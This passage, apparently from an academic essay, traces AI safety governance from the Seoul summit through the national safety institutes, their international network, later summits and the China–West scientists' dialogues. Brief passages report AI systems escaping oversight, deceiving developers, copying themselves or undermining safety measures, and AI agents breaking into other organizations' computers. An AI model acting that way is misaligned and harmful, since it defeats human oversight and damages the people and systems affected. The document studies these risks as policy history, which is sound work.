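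The signatories put the practical part in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to make their testing methods compatible, create some tests together, monitor incidents, and share information about models where appropriate. They also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The network was only an aim at that point, since the annex contains no budget, membership rules or date.

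On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement. It was more specific than the Bletchley declaration about which AI abilities would be dangerous. An AI system might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and to develop proposals before the French summit. Companies made separate promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not listed in the ministers' statement.

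President Yoon Suk-yeol and Sunak jointly chaired the Seoul leaders' meeting, which took place online (China Daily, 2024). By Lampel and Meyer's criteria, that session was hardly a field-configuring event. Its interactional openness was low because the participants met by video call and had no free time to talk informally, so officials must have negotiated most of the text beforehand. Its mandate resembled Bletchley's, since leaders could direct only their own institutes. The summit mattered mainly because it gave a small group of governments a deadline to agree on how their institutes would work together.

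### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak and Donelan announced in April 2023, seven months before Bletchley, with £100 million in funding. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, by the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement, noted that the body had already been the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and judged that its purpose had stayed the same. The institute's job was somewhat narrower, however. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that it would keep the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the science ministry would take over the search for new uses of AI in public services.

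The founding paper gave the institute three functions: testing advanced systems, researching safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. Its staff would have priority access to new public supercomputers. Provided the institute could show it still needed the money, the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, which was further ahead than most academic safety groups could plan.

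The institute had little formal power. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies shared models with it voluntarily, and three years later Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still had no legal power to demand access. They nevertheless considered it highly effective, citing dozens of vulnerabilities that its staff found before models were released and its success in hiring technical specialists for less than companies would pay. The vulnerability count comes from the British government's own annual report, so it is not independent, but the hiring is easier to verify and is good evidence of pragmatic legitimacy.

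The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain. The US Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that writes technical standards, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its staff were to develop standards for testing AI models and for identifying AI-generated material, and to provide places for researchers to evaluate new risks.

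The American institute started with less money than the British one, receiving $10 million in March 2024, although the United States had far more AI companies to keep track of. It too depended on voluntary cooperation. The US Department of Commerce announced that Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had helped to design Biden's executive order, would lead it, with Elham Tabassi as a senior colleague. By the order's first anniversary, according to the department, the institute had staff and a consortium of about 280 members. Joining a consortium requires little of a company, so that number is a better measure of the institute's visibility than of its influence.

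### A network of institutes

Raimondo announced plans for an international network as the Seoul summit opened. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she promised a meeting later that year near San Francisco, where the American institute had recently opened an office.

Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members. But in September the American government confirmed Kenya as the last member instead, leaving both countries out for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was also absent, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. The ten members differed greatly in what they brought to the network.

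| Member | National body and its origin | Early budget or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Institute launched in November 2023 from a taskforce of April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce |
| United States | Institute announced in November 2023, two days after an executive order | $10 million |
| Japan | Institute founded in February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre of 2022, under a new name from May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
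| European Union | AI Office of May 2024, with enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act | – |
| Canada | Institute announced in April 2024 and founded in November | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | Institute announced in May 2024 and founded in November | At least 30 staff planned |
| France | Institute founded in January 2025 | – |
| Australia | Institute announced in November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
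| Kenya | No details at the time of joining | – |

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Their mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), expressly builds on the Seoul agreement. They described the network as a forum for technical expertise. It could not give orders to its members, each of which answered to its own government.

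Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research at the San Francisco meeting, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. All of it was for reducing the risks of synthetic content, such as nonconsensual sexual images and voices cloned for fraud. Britain had left misinformation and similar harms out of the main scope of its own summit a year earlier. Ten governments with different priorities probably found it easier to agree on synthetic content than on loss of control. The largest single contribution for that year was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the next administration closed in 2025.

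The joint tests were more modest and perhaps more useful. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Without knowing this, two governments might reach different conclusions about the same model and not understand why.

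The second exercise measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names every member except the United States among the participants. In July 2025 members published a third exercise, on AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

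That exercise accompanied a meeting in Vancouver. The AI Security Institute reported that members met again in San Diego in December, alongside the NeurIPS conference, and discussed how to agree on evaluation methods. After that meeting, Britain became the coordinator and the network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as reflecting long-term priorities. In July 2026, members met in Seoul during ICML, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). Government scientists were now travelling to meet researchers at the same conferences where, a decade earlier, volunteers had to propose a one-day workshop to get AI safety included.

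### The International AI Safety Report

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries present supported a plan for a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. He suited an audience of sceptics because he had won the Turing Award for work on deep learning and sat on the United Nations' scientific advisory board. But he was hardly neutral about the danger, since he had helped the Future of Life Institute with its call for a pause.

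Bengio chaired the group of academics who wrote the report. Each country at the summit could nominate a representative to an advisory panel, and the British institute provided the secretariat. The writers were to summarize existing research without recommending policies. The representatives advised, but the writers decided what to include, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This protected the report from diplomatic bargaining. It also meant that a government could nominate a panel member without accepting the report's conclusions.

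An interim version of the International AI Safety Report was published in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the French summit. Its 96 contributors divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and dependence on a few companies. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules, while those that wait may act too late to prevent harm.

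The International AI Safety Report was timed to the summits, but AI soon advanced too quickly for an annual report. An update in October 2025 covered reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and new difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI systems. The second full edition was published on schedule on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India, although the US government withheld its support. It might not have appeared at all if it had needed every government's approval.

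### What would have existed anyway?

In a statement to Parliament on what the Bletchley summit had achieved, ministers said they had launched the world's first AI safety institute. This is less impressive because Britain would very probably have had a government team testing advanced AI without the summit. The taskforce already had money, researchers and a promise of priority access from leading companies before the summit. Sunak had also announced the institute on 26 October, as Donelan (2023) reminded a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

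The summit gave the government a reason to make that team permanent by a certain date, and an audience for the announcement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and Singapore and the United States agreed to work with it. Germany was less enthusiastic, "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation. Public praise did not oblige the companies to hand over their models, but it would have made a later refusal more awkward.

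Bletchley's influence on the American institute is harder to judge. Biden's order had given NIST a central part in evaluating AI, as the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* explained when he signed it. The White House had also obtained voluntary promises from American companies in July. NIST would therefore have worked on testing without the summit. Yet the order came two days before the summit, and the Commerce Department gave its new body the same name Sunak had used for Britain's six days earlier. The summit probably influenced the institute's name, timing and foreign partnerships more than its basic work.

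The network and the scientific report owe more to the summits. Pairs of governments would have cooperated on testing anyway, as Britain and Singapore had already agreed to do, but a common group of ten with joint exercises came directly out of Seoul. Before Bletchley, Britain had published its own papers on the dangers of frontier AI, one of them based partly on intelligence assessments (UK government, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*). Bengio could also have gathered academics to write a review without any government. But neither the British papers nor an academic review would have involved 30 countries, whose part in the process makes the report more than another survey of the literature.

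Many of the summits' other results were only announcements. The agreement to test models before release was voluntary, proposals for binding rules were left to later meetings, and the thresholds discussed at Seoul still had to be written. Even joining the Seoul agreement did not automatically lead to an institute. Australia joined in May 2024 but did not announce one until 18 months later.

Germany took longer still, although it had taken part in both summits and signed the Seoul statement. The summits had given it a model to copy and partners to join, but its National Security Council decided to create an institute only in June 2026, two years after Seoul. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the issue had gained wider attention during a debate about whether criminals might use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to attack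 German banks.

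## Why did later summits move away from safety?

By the time Germany decided to create an institute, the summits no longer had much to do with AI safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 references to the subject in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement of February 2025 and none in the New Delhi declaration a year later. Organization scholars had studied how the UN climate conferences also drifted from their original purpose.

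### What happened to the climate conferences

Governments began holding annual climate conferences in 1995. At the third, in Kyoto in 1997, they agreed on legally binding emission targets for industrialized countries, but achieved much less at later ones. In *On melting summits*, Elke Schüßler, Charles-Clemens Rüling and Bettina Wittneben tried to explain why. They observed 13 major climate meetings, interviewed participants and outside experts, and coded all 204 issues of a bulletin that reported on the conferences up to 2011.

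They looked at how much each conference felt like a deadline (its temporal boundedness) and how freely different groups talked to one another there (its interactional openness). *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic?* (Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben, 2013), a talk about the study, contrasted a few high-stakes conferences, such as Kyoto and Copenhagen, with the ordinary ones in between. Participants at high-stakes conferences felt more pressure to settle something, but the groups mixed less. An observer at the 2008 conference in Poznań was glad that people thought it less important, because everyone was "more relaxed" and more open to the observer's own issues.

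After the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, the conferences were no longer bounded or open. More people came, and they wanted more varied things. As the list of issues grew, delegations had to spend more time coordinating among themselves, and nobody could follow the whole agenda.

Governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. Technical negotiators had failed to reconcile their positions beforehand, so the organizers tried to create pressure in other ways. The Danish hosts called the conference a "summit". Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, asked the advertising industry for help with publicity, which led to a campaign with the slogan "Hopenhagen". The UN also added separate preparatory meetings, where heads of state made well-publicized statements.

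These efforts backfired. The political talks became disconnected from the technical ones, delegates heard rumours of a parallel negotiation, and so many people came that the logistics broke down. Schüßler and colleagues concluded that Copenhagen had neither a firm deadline nor open discussion.

Later climate conferences mainly served field maintenance, keeping the field and its events going without changing its rules or results. *Durban as a case in point* (Schüßler, 2011) described how negotiators postponed decisions, drew up roadmaps and scheduled further events. Many campaigners still came because the conference gave them a fixed date to organize around, but those who most wanted change began looking for other forums, such as the World People's Conference on Climate Change. The decline was not necessarily permanent, since governments adopted a new climate treaty in Paris in 2015.

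If AI summits developed as the climate conferences did, their agendas and guest lists would grow, governments would put off difficult decisions, and the people who cared most about the original subject would meet elsewhere. But a treaty and a permanent secretariat kept the climate conferences on one subject even when they achieved little. Each host of an AI summit could choose a new agenda and even a new name, so the series could lose its subject altogether.

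### Paris, February 2025

The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the entire subject of the Bletchley summit, was now part of the trust theme.

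The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covers poorer countries' access to AI, competition between companies, jobs and, for the first time at one of these summits, energy use. In a single paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the promises companies made there. The only specific risk they committed to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which Britain had left outside the main scope of its own summit. The statement's six references to safety overstate its importance, because two are the word "safe" in lists of adjectives and another is the name of the Bletchley summit.

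J. D. Vance, who had become US vice president three weeks earlier, was more direct. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which Britain had put in the name of the first summit. He argued that conferences on new technology were often too "risk averse", that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also warned foreign governments that tightening their rules on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake".

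European leaders disagreed with Vance less than the confrontation suggested. The broadcaster DW reported that Macron, in his closing speech, also favoured cutting red tape, but still thought AI needed regulation if people were to trust it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also promised less red tape and announced €200 billion in AI investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

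Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson agreed with much of the text but said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, said it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with. In July, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

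The American government gave no reason for refusing to sign, but judging by Vance's speech, it disliked international regulation. Britain complained that the statement was too vague, so the Law Gazette described the two countries' reasons as apparently contrary. If the British explanation was sincere, Britain, which had started the summits, refused to sign partly because the other governments no longer said enough about the dangers. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain its refusal equally well.

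Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Others were pleased that it had moved on from safety. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the new emphasis "a welcome shift", although the title shows that they were disappointed with the summit in other ways.

### New names for the institutes

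Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which stayed within NIST. Singh and colleagues describe a general shift among such bodies from concerns about bias and free speech to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The new scope looks narrower, though they call it broader, because Britain's list for Bletchley had included both dangers from the start.

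The new names probably reflect a change in the legitimacy of the word "safety" more than a change in the work. In 2023 the word helped ministers justify spending on AI testing, but by 2025 the American government associated it with regulation and excessive caution. "Security" was easier to defend, because governments already have ministries and budgets for it. British officials could keep the staff and most of the tests while describing them in terms that a sceptical minister or ally would accept. The American change went further, because promoting innovation is a different aim from preventing harm and may conflict with it.

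### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and it was much larger than the earlier summits. About 600,000 people attended over six days, many presumably to see the exhibition, which had more than 300 exhibitors. Twenty-two heads of state or government came, and more than 100 countries sent delegations.

The organizers chose the themes of people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups on subjects such as skills, science and energy-efficient AI. According to Singh and colleagues, earlier hosts had asked how to develop and govern the most capable models safely. India wanted to discuss how AI could help people poorly served by existing technology, for example in farming, health care and education. That was a reasonable priority for a country with few frontier AI companies and more than a billion potential users.

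Safety was part of the preparations. One working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in developing countries. In the final declaration, AI Impact Summit (2026), the corresponding heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and governments recognize a "Trusted AI Commons" that appears to be the same project. Negotiators probably removed the word "safety" on purpose.

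The governments promised very little. They mostly "take note of" projects or "recognize" their importance, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text. The embassy's page lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as signatories, while Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries. China, Russia, Britain and the United States all signed. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI, but another explanation is that the declaration was easy to sign because, like the Asilomar principles of 2017, it required little.

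Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, separately promised to publish anonymized findings about how people use their systems and to improve their testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell considered any commitments at all a good sign and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people had discussed loss of control, child safety and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome omitted these risks.

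The summit was more successful as a business event. Nolan reported that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralized oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

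### Did the AI summits follow the same course?

The table compares the four summits.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Five themes, with safety under "trust in AI" | Seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI |
| Attendance | About 150 people | Leaders online, then ministers from 27 countries and the EU | More than 1,000 people | About 600,000 people, including visitors to the exhibition |
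| Support for the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | At least 87 countries and the EU |
| References to safety | 15 | 14 | 6 | None |
| Governments' main commitments | A scientific report, and testing of models before release | A network of institutes | A platform for public-interest AI, and studies of energy and jobs | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and skills |
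| Companies' main commitments | To let governments help test new models | Safety frameworks, from 16 companies | Investment, including about €110 billion from private investors in France | Data on usage and tests in more languages, from 13 companies |

Much of this fits the climate study. The issues and participants multiplied, and governments let deadlines lapse. Ministers at Seoul intended to develop proposals for thresholds of severe risk before the Paris summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any thresholds.

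The New Delhi summit's openness is harder to judge. People from many more countries could attend, and it was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation. But a crowd of 600,000 does not guarantee that different groups will talk to each other, as Copenhagen had shown on a smaller scale. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out that organizers had excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The dates also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

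The climate study does not explain why the AI summits changed so quickly. The climate conferences lost their focus over more than a decade, while the AI series had a different agenda within 15 months of Bletchley. Field maintenance also only partly describes what happened in New Delhi. Climate negotiators kept returning to the same unresolved issues, whereas the Indian hosts replaced the old subject with the spread of AI to poorer countries. New Delhi may turn out to have been a field-configuring event for the new subject.

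### Hosts, Washington and the race for investment

The simplest explanation is that each host shaped its summit around its own goals. Britain hoped to lead the world in AI safety, France wanted investment and European alternatives to American technology, and India wanted AI to serve development. The timing supports this explanation, because France had widened the agenda before Donald Trump's new administration had time to influence it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues), an Oxford Martin School policy memo from January 2025, already described the French tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture.

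The change of government in Washington better explains why the word "safety" became a problem. Under Joe Biden, the United States founded a safety institute and chaired the first meeting of the international network. Under Trump, it renamed the institute and withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report. It also refused to sign the Paris statement, which mentioned safety six times, but signed the New Delhi declaration, which didn't mention it. This suggests that the word mattered, but the texts also differed in other ways. The Paris signatories supported a UN dialogue on AI governance and mentioned gender equality, and the Trump administration may have objected more strongly to those passages.

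Competition also contributed to the shift away from safety. In the weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, and governments backed their own AI companies. "We're in the race," Macron declared. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act to reduce bureaucracy and promote innovation. Countries had also competed in 2023, but Rishi Sunak's government had wanted Britain to be the home of safety regulation. By 2025 countries were competing for data centres and investment, and a host that emphasised the dangers of AI might have discouraged the investors it had invited.

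A more optimistic explanation is that safety had become routine. By 2025 it had institutes, a network and a regular scientific report, so heads of government no longer needed to hold a separate summit on it. The technical work of the network and the report did continue. But this does not explain the new names, since people rarely rename an institution because its purpose has become uncontroversial. It also fits badly with Brakel's account of New Delhi, in which people found the risks more urgent than before and governments still left those risks out.

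The agenda probably widened mostly because of the hosts' interests, and the word "safety" disappeared mostly because of American politics. Competition made both changes easier. Existing institutions help explain why safety work continued despite them.

### Safety moves to the side events

Alanoca and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, noticed that as the official summits turned towards innovation and national AI companies, events outside the main programme became more formal meeting places for people who work on AI safety and ethics. This is another development one would expect from the climate study. They mention AI Safety Connect, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, the Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance and the Global South AI Research Colloquium.

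Alanoca and Okolo give no attendance figures for these events, so it is unclear how many people moved to them or whether those people would otherwise have spoken in the main halls. They also sympathize with the groups that felt left out. But their observation matches what Schüßler saw in Durban, where some campaigners had gone elsewhere and many others had scheduled their own activities around the official conference. An organizer of a side event in New Delhi could count on ministers, company staff and researchers from many countries being there, regardless of what the declaration left out.

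A side event gives the field only a weak mandate and has no declaration to negotiate, so its participants may find it easier to talk openly, as the observer in Poznań did. AI safety researchers were in a similar position around 2015, when they ran workshops at machine learning conferences, but now they had government institutes and well-funded organizations behind them. Losing the main stage therefore set the field back less than it would have ten years earlier.

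Safety and ethics groups also had a rare shared grievance. Alanoca and Okolo criticize the turn away from safety, but they think none of the summits, including Bletchley, had put solidarity or the effects of AI on society at the centre.

### A plan to keep the summits on one subject

Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that the series might lose political attention and that its focus might drift. They included Yoshua Bengio, researchers from several Chinese institutions and an employee of Google DeepMind. Some had helped create the field they wanted to keep on the agenda, so their preference for advanced AI is not surprising. But they also made a practical argument that other international bodies already discussed AI in general and none specialized in the most capable systems.

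One proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. In the first, about 16 members, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, would discuss the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies present. The second would cover the public benefits of AI, and the host would choose the specific topics and invite a wider group. Political declarations would concentrate on advanced AI, so a host could add topics without displacing safety.

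The rest of the plan concerned continuity:

- Regions would take turns to host, and countries within each region would bid for the summit two years in advance.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, an arrangement that diplomats call a troika.
- A small permanent staff would keep records and follow up on promises.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits, because AI changes too quickly for a yearly discussion.

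Velasco and colleagues recognized a difficulty with this plan. Leaders such as Sunak and Macron put effort into a summit partly because they could shape it to suit their own countries, and stricter rules would give them less reason to do so. A core group of AI powers would also leave out most of the countries that New Delhi brought in. The plan could have kept safety on the French and Indian agendas, but it could not have made the Trump administration sign a statement about safety. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that political will would matter more than any institutional design.

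One part of the plan has more or less happened anyway, since the next two hosts have time to prepare. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. But advance notice does not oblige either of them to focus on safety again. Alanoca and Okolo have asked the Swiss organizers to involve civil society in planning the agenda and to help participants with visas and costs.

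### Leaders return to the subject

While the summits were changing, the United Nations was building its own forum. In the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The UN held the first dialogue in July 2026. Every member state can take part, so the dialogue has a stronger claim to represent the world than any AI summit had. Universal membership also makes agreement harder, which is why Velasco and colleagues had rejected it for the summits. If the UN takes over the broader questions, the Swiss hosts will have room for a narrower agenda.

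The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, discussed AI's dangers directly with each other. After their leaders met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), neither government put that in writing.

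On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The proposal, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), covers human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham intends to pursue it in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies. At the start of December it was still only a proposal.

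These leaders were discussing loss of control, one of the two dangers that Britain had chosen for Bletchley, but the summits are unlikely to be the main reason they took it up. The most recent summit had left safety out of its declaration only seven months before the September talks. Between that summit and the talks, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Governments that want a channel for AI incidents presumably have actual incidents in mind. Burnham gave a different reason, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which suggests that the pace of progress mattered as well as the break-ins.

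The earlier summits may have made it easier to respond. Burnham's officials could consult a government institute that had tested advanced models for three years, and China had accepted a text about "issues of control" in 2023. It is hard to say how much this helped, because a government whose health or defence systems might be next would probably have demanded human control of AI even without the Bletchley summit.

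Leaders also took the subject outside the AI summits. Trump and Xi discussed it in their own talks, and Burnham chose the G20, although the next AI summit was less than seven months away. Schüßler had seen dissatisfied campaigners leave the climate conferences for other forums, and now the government that founded the AI summits was looking elsewhere too.

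## How did AI safety gain standing outside Europe and North America?

Chinese officials were talking about keeping AI under human control before Britain held the first summit. Chinese scientists with government connections took up the subject alongside foreign colleagues, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly warned about losing control of AI. By then, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India had also given AI safety official standing. Singapore hosted researchers from rival countries, and other Asian governments founded institutes around the time of a summit.

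### Scientists from China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings of senior scientists and policy experts, who spend a few days together and then sign a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started them with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

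The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. The Bletchley summit began less than two weeks later. Max Tegmark and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the statement. It recommended independent audits of the most advanced models and "clear red lines" that would require developers to shut down any system that crossed them, along with all its copies (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

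At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists proposed some of those red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* ruled out AI systems reproducing or upgrading themselves without explicit human approval and help. It also ruled out their seeking power, deceiving developers, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton signed this statement too. On the second day the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account may be generous, because it was published by the research organization FAR.AI, whose Adam Gleave had signed the first statement.

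In Venice later that year, the participants proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that countries could enforce this by making it a condition of access to their markets.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a more urgent statement than earlier ones, which had mostly described future risks. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council.

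By the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the signatories considered the most pressing danger to be criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The agreement should be a "legal compact", not only voluntary promises, according to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The scientists were still asking for the thresholds that ministers had not set after Seoul.

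The dialogues have a weak field mandate, since no government has to do what the scientists recommend. But their interactional openness is unusually high, because few other meetings let American, Canadian and Chinese computer scientists discuss AI safety together for three days. They could also have more influence than a typical workshop because several of the Chinese participants had access to people in power.

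### Did the dialogues change what Chinese officials said?

The table lists the dialogues alongside official Chinese texts. Most of the official quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025). MIRI wants an international agreement on AI and chose statements that make one look possible, so the table is a better guide to when officials first used certain words than to how much they cared.

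| Date | Scientists' dialogues | Official Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | Ethical norms from the science ministry: AI should always be "under human control" |
| July 2023 | – | Ambassador to the UN: people must be able "to press the stop button" |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park: red lines and rapid shutdown | Global AI Governance Initiative: discuss an international institution within the UN |
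| March 2024 | Beijing: no copying or self-improvement without approval | – |
| July 2024 | – | Communist Party plenum: set up a system to supervise AI safety |
| April 2025 | – | Politburo study session: technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Shanghai: red lines that others can verify | Premier Li Qiang: people should always control AI |
| April 2026 | London: legally agreed thresholds for testing | – |
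| July 2026 | – | Xi: "forestall loss of control" |

Official texts included the idea of human control two years before the first dialogue, so the dialogues did not introduce it. They did not introduce the idea of warning systems either. The ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, well before the Politburo session that seems to echo the scientists' concerns.

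The scientists at the Beijing dialogue used the phrase "loss of control" in March 2024, and Xi used it in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. In September, China's AI regulator also flagged the risk, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Other influences could have contributed in the more than two years between the scientists' use of the phrase and Xi's, and China had already signed a declaration about problems of control at Bletchley, four months before the Beijing dialogue.

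Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered a simpler explanation in the same forum. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Once Chinese models approached the frontier, she argued, China had to address the fears of foreign customers and governments if it wanted to lead. As with the Puerto Rico conference, progress in AI may explain much of the change.

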